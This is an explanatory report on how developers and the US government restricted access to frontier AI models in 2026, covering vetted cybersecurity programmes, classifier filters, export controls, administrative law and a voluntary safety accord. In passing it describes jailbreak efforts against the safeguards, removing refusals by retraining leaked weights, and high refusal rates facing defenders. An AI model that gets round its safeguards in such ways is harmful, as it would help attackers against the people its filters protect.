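# Who sets access rules for powerful AI models when no legislature has authorised them

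## What access to a powerful AI model means, and who can restrict it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use these models to write software, analyse documents and run long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the models covered by the US government's review framework as those that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It gives no fixed size or test score.

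Most software is available to anyone willing to pay for it. Frontier models mostly were too until 2026, when first a developer and then the US government began to withhold some of them. An access rule is any rule that determines who may use a model, which of its capabilities they may use, or on what conditions. Examples include a ban on foreign users, a filter that keeps the public from getting help with hacking, and Anthropic's June 2026 condition that it would keep all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days to look for misuse.

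### Why the same skill helps attackers and defenders

Most of these restrictions exist because of models' skill at finding flaws in software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it; an exploit is code that makes use of a vulnerability. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, that it had used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities in a few weeks. The software's makers had not known about them, and some were in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel so that someone with an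 ordinary account could take control of the whole machine.

A defender who wants to repair a flaw first has to find it, and often has to write an exploit to prove that it matters. An attacker takes the same two steps, so both can send the model identically worded requests. The company running the model may have little other information to distinguish them.

Early access can give defenders more time. Anthropic told the maintainers of the affected software about the flaws, and for many that were still unpatched it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations with early access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. Each one remains exploitable until someone writes a patch and users install it. This is a decent argument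 for giving defenders a model some months before everyone else, though it assumes that somebody can tell defenders from attackers and that defenders without early access can safely wait.

### Weights, filtered access and fuller access

"Access" can mean having the model itself, using it through a filter, or using it with part of the filter removed. A rule about one of these may have no effect on another.

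A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer and without an account that could be closed. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, and they cannot take them back afterwards. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, describes running one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop. Models that fit on a laptop are much less capable than the most powerful ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

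Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company. Every request passes through the host, which can log it, refuse it or stop serving the customer. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange. If they detect a cybersecurity, biology or chemistry topic, or an attempt to copy the model by training another one on its answers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to get past a wide margin before it does damage.

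Hosted access with fewer safeguards is the same service with some of those classifiers turned off for a restricted list of users. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but its users can get cybersecurity help that Fable 5 users can't. Anthropic planned another version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers still on.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also differ only to the extent that the filters work. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that the safeguards fail to catch them, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that outsiders offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak had found none in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. It added that preventing all such jailbreaks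 is probably impossible. Anyone who thinks the filters are weak will see little difference between releasing Fable 5 to the public and releasing Mythos 5. Disagreement over the filters reached a crisis within days of the launch.

A rural hospital's security team that wants to check its patient-record software for flaws would find Fable 5 of limited use, because the model's classifiers are meant to detect attempts to find vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 would suit the job, but the hospital would need to be one of Anthropic's partners, and in late June 2026 it would also have needed the government's approval. The team could download an open-weight model without permission, but would probably find fewer of the flaws with it.

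A Canadian biologist at a university in Boston could have opened Fable 5 on 9 June like anyone else, but Opus 4.8 would have answered most of her biology questions. Three days later she would have lost access to Fable 5, though a model already on her own computer would have kept working. The US government had barred every foreign national from Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Her American colleagues would have lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login.

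Access is easier for a hobbyist in some ways, because any ordinary subscriber can use Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the November successor, without a recommendation. But the fuller cybersecurity access that Anthropic has offered since October is only for qualifying security professionals, so a hobbyist who wants to experiment without filters has to run a model on their own laptop.

### The actors and their legal tools

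In the United States, government can restrict access through statutes, executive orders and agency action. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. At the federal level, both houses of Congress must vote for it and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote and can tell agencies how to use their powers, but it cannot give them a power over private companies that neither the Constitution nor a statute provides. It is also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an October 2023 order on AI safety lasted until 20 January 2025, when the next president rescinded it. Agency action is a department or agency's use of its legal powers, such as adopting a general rule, refusing a licence or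 sending an order to a single company. A court can set agency action aside if the agency exceeded its legal powers.

The actors that matter most are these:

- Developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the models, control the weights, and decide whom to serve and with which filters.
- Cloud hosts, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, offer the models to their own customers. Amazon has a further part in the story, since its researchers wrote the report on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June ban.
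- The White House issues executive orders and also deals with companies directly. Two of its offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit a release in June, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
- The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs the export controls that cover most commercial technology. BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) explains.
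- The National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic intelligence for the military, decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. It got this task in June from Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks. Under the same order it is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including, where appropriate, the models that the NSA has designated.
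- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let it examine theirs before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). It has $10 million a year and no permanent head, the Associated Press reported in November in a story that ran as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and it has a new name, CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".
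- Congress passes statutes and controls budgets. In July the Congressional Research Service, which advises it, laid out a choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring tests of some models before release.
- Courts rule on whether an agency stayed within its powers, once somebody sues. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over the June ban, according to Mondaq.

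### The events of 2026

The model names are easy to confuse. Anthropic's April model was Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. The Mondaq article, though otherwise useful, mistakenly calls the April model Mythos 5.

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected partners, under the name Project Glasswing.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show new models to the government early.
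- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone.
- 26 June: OpenAI opens its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 government-approved organisations. The government lets roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.
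- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide, a day after the government lifted the controls.
- 8 July: With the White House's clearance, OpenAI prepares to release GPT-5.6 generally the next day, Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports.
- 3 August: The White House announces that it has finished the review framework that the June order called for, but does not publish it, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
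- 29 September: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- 3 December: Officials and signatories set the accord's first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists: internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

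The people who made these decisions acted on different bases. Anthropic chose its April partners as the owner of the model. The Commerce Department invoked its export-control powers. White House staff made a request of OpenAI. OpenAI agreed but made clear that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Each of them was able to restrict access, but that does not settle whether they had the right to do so.

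## Access rules written by developers

A developer doesn't need permission to turn a customer away, because a private business can generally choose whom it serves, within limits such as anti-discrimination laws. A company that hosts its own model can therefore write an access rule and enforce it the same day.

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full weights in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This delayed access but did little to control it, since anyone could download each version once it was released. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and let people use the model on its servers instead. In a 2022 paper, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane called this kind of arrangement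 "structured access", in which people use a model without having a copy of it and the developer keeps some control over what they do with it.

### Contracts, checks and filters

The written part of a developer's access rule is a contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts terms of service, which refer to usage policies that list what customers may not do. OpenAI, for example, forbids "cyber abuse", which covers break-ins, password theft and attacks that knock a service offline. The ban does not cover malware analysis or authorised security tests that do no real-world harm.

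A contractual duty binds only the customers who agreed to it. If they break it, the company can close their account or sue them for its losses. A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and the state can punish those who break it. Suppose a thief steals a security firm's login to one of OpenAI's less filtered models and uses it to attack a bank. The thief has committed a crime, despite having no contract with OpenAI. The firm may have committed no crime, but OpenAI's terms make it responsible for everything that happens under its login. If the firm had also broken those terms, say by sharing the login, it could have to cover any damages the bank won from OpenAI, without the usual cap on its liability.

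A contract is of little use against someone who lies about who they are, so developers also check identities. In 2025, OpenAI began using identity documents to verify organisations that connect their own software to its models. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out that this check verified the organisation and not the individual users. Under OpenAI's current terms for security professionals, its approval covers specific users as well as the organisation.

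Location is a cruder test. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. A Chinese company could get round such a list by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership rule. It barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in places Anthropic does not serve, wherever it operates. Anthropic's reason was that governments such as China's can compel these companies to share data or help their intelligence services. In principle, a developer can check a company's ownership in company records. It is much harder to check each user's nationality, on which the Commerce Department's June order depended.

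Developers also control access through filters, which act on each request whether or not the customer has read the contract. A developer can change everyone's access at once by changing the filters. Anthropic reports in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of this successor to Fable 5 can now look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The rural hospital that got little from Fable 5 would get more from Fable 5.1 without applying for anything.

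Monitoring catches some of what the filters miss, but customers sometimes find it hard to accept. According to the page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November model for vetted users, Anthropic still retains traffic for 30 days by default, which is awkward for a bank or hospital with confidential records. Anthropic is building a system that runs the automated checks on data kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some verified security customers can keep their existing arrangements without retention. OpenAI has the same difficulty, and warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit its more permissive models where it cannot see the traffic, or where customers reach them through another company's platform and it knows less about who they are.

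### One applicant, from application to revocation

OpenAI's programme for security professionals is the easiest to follow because the company publishes long help pages about it. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general-purpose models. Daybreak Red loosens them on more of these models and adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity.

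Suppose a client has asked a self-employed security tester in writing to look for holes in its website, and she wants an AI model's help. She first has to meet detailed conditions published by OpenAI. She must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, turn on extra account protection and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI names two models of key that it will not accept. If she lives in a region that Daybreak does not cover, she cannot continue her application, although she can still use ChatGPT.

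Next she proves her identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this involves a government identity document and "know your customer" checks, like those banks make on new account holders. OpenAI says it then considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A freelancer with three clients cannot know how much she strengthens that ecosystem, or how much she would need to.

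If OpenAI turns an applicant down, its support staff cannot override the decision or tell her anything about the checks behind it. She can try again if the sign-up process offers another attempt. She can also report a technical fault, such as a verification page that will not load, but this helps only if the fault caused the refusal. Because no government agency made the decision, she cannot ask a court to review it as she might if she had been refused a government licence.

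Suppose instead that OpenAI approves her. As an individual she can apply only for Blue, which gives her fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. The newer and stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Red is for approved organisations, though a few individuals have it as an exception.

For some kinds of work, the difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI restricts its models both with external filters and by training them to decline certain requests, and Blue removes only the filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue would therefore probably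 be of little use to a tester who has to prove that a hole is exploitable. It is meant for more ordinary defensive work, like analysing malware or checking that a patch holds, and the test does not measure how much it helps there. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

She might then join a firm that has Red. The firm will have signed OpenAI's additional terms, vouching for the information in its application and agreeing to report material changes and let only its own staff use the access. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced model, it needs separate approval and must connect from network addresses that OpenAI has cleared in advance.

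Both she and the firm can lose access later. She would lose her individual access if she switched off the extra account protection or no longer had a qualifying key. OpenAI would notify her, and she would have to fix the problem, prove her identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. A firm is less able to predict when it would lose access, because OpenAI may suspend or end it without a refund whenever it decides "in its sole discretion" that this is necessary.

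Users can also lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue because of a fault it found in its verification process. It apologised, took responsibility for the error, and asked them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access. Having to reapply is a poor remedy for someone in the middle of a job, though nothing suggests that OpenAI breached the contract.

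### How the programmes differ

Anthropic and Google run comparable programmes. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's programme, Fairwind, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions. Anthropic has a second programme, for biologists, which it discusses in *Expanding support for scientists*.

| Programme | Admitted | Who qualifies | What members can use | Source |
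|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April 2026) | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from June | Organisations whose code, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe, and which meet Anthropic's security requirements | Mythos models | Anthropic |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak (OpenAI, February 2026) | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as OpenAI planned in April | Adults and organisations doing authorised defensive work; organisations only for Red | Fewer refusals on general models; special cybersecurity models with Red | OpenAI and OpenAI |
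| Fairwind (Google, September 2026) | More than 650 partners | Governments, critical infrastructure and core technology platforms first, after a background check | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and CodeMender, an agent that writes patches | Flynn and Google DeepMind |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | First participants enrolled | Life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted | The biology capabilities of Mythos models | Anthropic and Anthropic |

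The cybersecurity programmes all rest on the case for giving defenders a head start. The companies disagree about how many defenders to let in.

Anthropic's launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and it also gave access to over 40 other organisations that look after critical software. When it expanded the programme in June, it estimated that for most of the new partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said it had not released the model generally because, as far as it knew, neither it nor any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. That is a serious argument for limiting access, but a test based on the number of people at risk favours very large organisations. Our rural hospital would never pass it, though the company that writes its patient-record software might. Anthropic conceded in the same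 announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools like these, but it had given access to only about 200.

OpenAI took a different position in April, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria and, over time, automated checks in place of manual decisions. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, OpenAI's later action plan argues against restricting such systems to a limited group of approved partners. That description fit Glasswing fairly well at the time.

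OpenAI's Blue comes fairly close to this, since an individual with a passport, a paid plan and a security key can apply. But OpenAI still decides each case, partly on how useful the applicant would be to everyone else, which is hard to call objective. GPT-6 Cyber is further away, because it goes only to organisations that have passed two approvals. OpenAI's objection is perhaps best read as an objection to short, hand-picked lists, since the company does not seem to have given up deciding who gets access.

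Anthropic has meanwhile moved towards taking applications for access. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches through a separate product, Claude Security. These customers could not ask the model for anything else. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access under its Cyber Verification Program to security teams that apply, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The US government has been involved in some of this; SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic was expanding Glasswing alongside government partners.

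Google published no selection criteria when it restricted an earlier cybersecurity model in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). With Fairwind, it named the groups that get priority and said it reviews an applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must keep track of who uses it, and may not resell it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and those that aren't yet customers get a link to instructions for signing up. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan, though it warns that no purchase or contract guarantees admission. Both companies are therefore selling products to the people and organisations they judge trustworthy.

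Smaller organisations have a few other routes to access. OpenAI takes requests for subsidised access from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software, but warns on the form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor a timeline. Flynn notes that any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with Google's publicly available models without joining Fairwind.

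Google, by contrast, only briefly delayed wider access to Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October it gave the model to a small group of cyber defenders. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reports that the model had scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them, both without guardrails. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a gradual release that would reach more Fairwind partners before the public. On 10 November Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its $100-a-month plan, according to The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers*.

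That gave the first defenders 13 days. They probably didn't fix much in that time, because Anthropic had reported in June that confirming, disclosing and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Google may instead have wanted the time to evaluate its safeguards and gather feedback from the first users, which Business Today describes it as still doing. Two weeks is a more plausible length for that.

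The argument for a head start is weaker in biology. A software company can send a patch to every customer overnight, but a vaccine against a new disease takes far longer than a few weeks. So the case for admitting biologists early rests mostly on the value of their research. Anthropic's public Fable models had left biologists to use the weaker Opus models for such work. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through an access programme that Anthropic developed with the US government.

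### Where a developer's control ends

A developer can no longer enforce most of these rules once it publishes the weights or a thief copies them. The outer filters stay on the company's servers, and someone with the weights and some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. A licence can still impose contractual duties. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Such terms work against a large competitor with a legal department but do little to stop an anonymous attacker.

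A developer can therefore withhold only what people can't get from a downloadable model. In late October the best hosted models were clearly ahead of downloadable ones. Hindustan Times reported scores of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, scored 46, behind Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 50 but well ahead of the American model Grok 4.7 at 34. The leaders have improved since then. In Anthropic's comparison, its November model Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on one programming test, against 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

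A 13-point gap on a general index does not measure how much worse Kimi would be at breaking into a computer. Flynn argues that smaller open-weight models may struggle to repair complex vulnerabilities and that security teams have to build their own tools around them. This is plausible, but Google has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the alternative.

The gap between open-weight models and the best hosted models also matters less for security than it seems to, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to find an unpatched flaw. Mythos Preview was good enough in April. If open-weight models keep improving, they will eventually reach that level, even if the best hosted models stay just as far ahead.

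OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which launched the original pilot, predicted that many models with strong cybersecurity skills would soon be widely available, some with open weights. The company's later action plan said such skills were unlikely to stay concentrated. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that many other companies would have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, an organisation that Anthropic left out in April, or an attacker, would wait at most about a year for a comparable model from another developer.

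## Binding rules and non-binding guidance

A developer's access rule binds customers because they accepted it. A government can bind people who never agreed, but only if it has the legal power and uses the right kind of document. A binding rule creates a legal duty, so the state can punish anyone who breaks it or a court can enforce it. Guidance is an official statement of what an authority advises or intends, and it creates no legal duty of its own. The two can be hard to tell apart, because officials sometimes write "must" in guidance and companies often follow guidance as carefully as the law.

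### The kinds of document

A document might require developers to have an outside auditor check every frontier model before release. In American law, the effect of that requirement depends on what kind of document it is in.

- A statute would bind every developer it described. Congress would have to pass it, and a developer that skipped the audit would face whatever penalties Congress had written in, such as a fine or a court order to stop selling the model.
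- A legislative rule, often called a regulation, would bind developers just as firmly. An agency writes one under a power that Congress has given it, and the penalties come from the same statute. The agency normally has to go through notice and comment: it publishes a proposal, considers the responses that people send in, and publishes a final version with its reasons. To repeal the rule, it has to do all this again.
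- An order or licence would bind only the company named in it. The agency would not need notice and comment, though some statutes require a hearing first. A company that disobeyed would face the statute's penalties or lose its licence.
- An interpretive rule would set out the agency's view that an existing law already requires the audit, perhaps because a statute demands "reasonable" precautions. It needs no notice and comment. A developer that skipped the audit would lose in court only if the judge agreed with the agency about what the statute means.
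- A policy statement would announce how the agency plans to use its discretion, for example that it will usually refuse export licences for unaudited models. This needs no notice and comment either. A developer cannot break a policy statement, and an agency that refused it a licence would still have to justify the refusal.
- An executive order would bind federal agencies but not developers. The president could order departments to buy only audited models, and could dismiss an official who ignored the order. It needs only the president's signature.
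- A voluntary commitment would bind nobody. A company only has to sign it, and breaking it carries no legal penalty unless some other law applies, such as the law on deceiving customers. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is voluntary too, but it helps signatories comply with a binding statute.

The notice-and-comment requirement comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Congress exempted interpretive rules, policy statements and agencies' rules about their own organisation and procedure. It has separately exempted export controls.

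### How courts tell a rule from guidance

Agencies can issue guidance without consulting anyone, which gives them a reason to call a document guidance. Courts therefore do not rely on the label alone when deciding whether a document is binding.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out what a binding regulation needs in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler had given the government reports on its hiring, and a defence agency was about to release them to outsiders who had requested them. A criminal statute forbids officials to reveal confidential business information unless the law authorises it. The court rejected the government's argument that Labor Department regulations provided that authorisation. It held that a regulation has the "force and effect of law" only if it affects people's rights and obligations, rests on a grant of power from Congress, and follows the procedure that Congress requires.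 The Labor Department's regulations met only the first condition. They rested on an executive order about job discrimination and had no link to a statute giving the department power over disclosure, and the department had issued them without notice and comment.

The same reasoning would apply to AI. A court would probably refuse to enforce a regulation forcing developers to hand over their models if the agency that wrote it could cite only a president's order in support.

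A second test is whether the agency stays free to decide otherwise. In January 1973, during a natural gas shortage, the Federal Power Commission announced which customers it thought pipelines should cut off first, ranking them by how they used the gas rather than by what their contracts promised. Richard Pierce, a lawyer who helped to challenge the announcement, recalled in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the shortage had closed hundreds of industrial facilities, so a low ranking was serious. Electricity companies with low rankings went to court, arguing that the commission should have held a comment period.

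In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the challengers. It held that the commission's announcement was a policy statement because it did not create a "binding norm". The commission still had to approve a plan for each pipeline, and customers could challenge the policy itself at that stage. The commission would then have to defend the policy as if it had never made the announcement.

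The judges contrasted this with a 1942 case. The Federal Communications Commission had adopted regulations to refuse a licence to any radio station with certain kinds of network contract. It described the regulations as a mere announcement of policy, but stations immediately cancelled or declined to renew their contracts with the broadcaster CBS, and the Supreme Court let CBS sue. Later rulings treat an immediate effect on rights and obligations as a sign that a document is binding. Open Casebook's *Non-Legislative Rules* collects some of these rulings for law students.

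This only partly helps businesses that lose access to a model through informal government pressure. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June at the White House's request, the businesses left out felt the effect at once, as CBS had. But the communications commission had adopted formal regulations, while the White House had made a request, so a court might well find no rule to review.

Courts also look at how officials use a document after issuing it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the same appeals court threw out Environmental Protection Agency guidance on how closely factories and power stations must monitor their air pollution. The guidance ended with a disclaimer that it created no rights or duties, which the judges dismissed as boilerplate. EPA officials were treating the guidance as settled, and the state officials who issued permits had good reason to think that the EPA would reject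 any permit that departed from it. An AI company could make the same argument if officials punished developers for declining a "voluntary" review. It would need evidence of what officials had done, which is hard to get when they communicate by phone.

A company must also show that the agency's action is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In that case, ranchers in Oregon challenged a wildlife agency's opinion that reservoirs needed more water to protect two species of fish. The opinion was formally only advice to the agency that ran the reservoirs. But that agency risked breaking endangered species law if it ignored the advice, so the Supreme Court treated the opinion as final.

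A developer would have more trouble challenging the NSA's decision that its product is a covered frontier model, Executive Order 14409's term for a model that passes the classified cyber threshold. The decision looks finished, but under the order the label mainly makes a model eligible for a review that developers can decline. If the label has no other legal effect, the developer would probably fail the second condition, even if it lost customers because of the label.

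Agencies have a lot of freedom when a document really is guidance. In 2006 the Labor Department advised that mortgage loan officers had no right to overtime pay, and in 2010 it announced the opposite without a comment period. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), because an agency that needs no comment period to issue an interpretive rule needs none to change it. But neither of the department's interpretations had the force of law.

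### Sorting the AI documents

The Commerce Department uses the "is informed" letter listed below to impose an export-licence requirement on a single company. The letter is binding, though whether the department had the power to use one against Fable 5 is a separate question.

| Document | Kind | Whom it binds | Comment period | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Executive order | Federal agencies | Not required | The president can discipline officials; outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order |
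| Review framework under that order (August 2026) | Voluntary arrangement, text unpublished | Nobody, according to the order | Not required | No published penalty |
| "Is informed" letter | Order to one company | The company that receives it | Not required | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |
| A developer's usage policy | Contract | Customers who accept it | Not required | Loss of the account, and possibly damages |
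| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Voluntary commitment | Nobody | Not required | No penalty in the text |

None of the five needed a comment period, although between them they affect almost everyone who uses a frontier model.

The executive order gives agencies many tasks with deadlines. CISA, for example, had 30 days to issue "Binding Operational Directives", which bind only civilian federal agencies. The most important provision for developers is section 3(c) of the Federal Register text, under which nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

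This is narrower than a promise that no agency will impose such a requirement. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' statutory powers intact, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. To win in court, Anthropic would therefore have had to show that the department had exceeded or misused its own powers. Showing that the June ban was contrary to the spirit of section 3(c) would not have been enough.

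### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has less legal force than the executive order. Trump signed it on 29 September with chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, whose companies host other developers' models, attended the meeting but did not sign.

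The accord itself takes up one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company agrees to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
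2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The accord sets no access rules and has no penalties. Each company still decides who may use its models and on what conditions, though an auditor's finding might lead it to hold back a model. Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could each pass a different audit.

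Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The comparison is strange because courts enforce the US Constitution and nobody can enforce the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads this as offering no support for legislating now. It also notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

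The September text had no dates. Officials and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. The White House's list of companies had SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company is to announce a roadmap for its technical controls and have its internal team and external auditor in place. The minimum standards for those controls are due a month later.

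The companies promised less about their boards. In the White House statement quoted by CNA, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, so a company that tried to hold the meeting and failed would not have broken its commitment. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, before the audit had begun.

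### How a voluntary promise can acquire force

Even so, a company that ignored the accord might suffer for it, most simply through bad publicity. On 1 January, any journalist can ask Meta who its auditor is, and Meta will find it awkward to have no answer.

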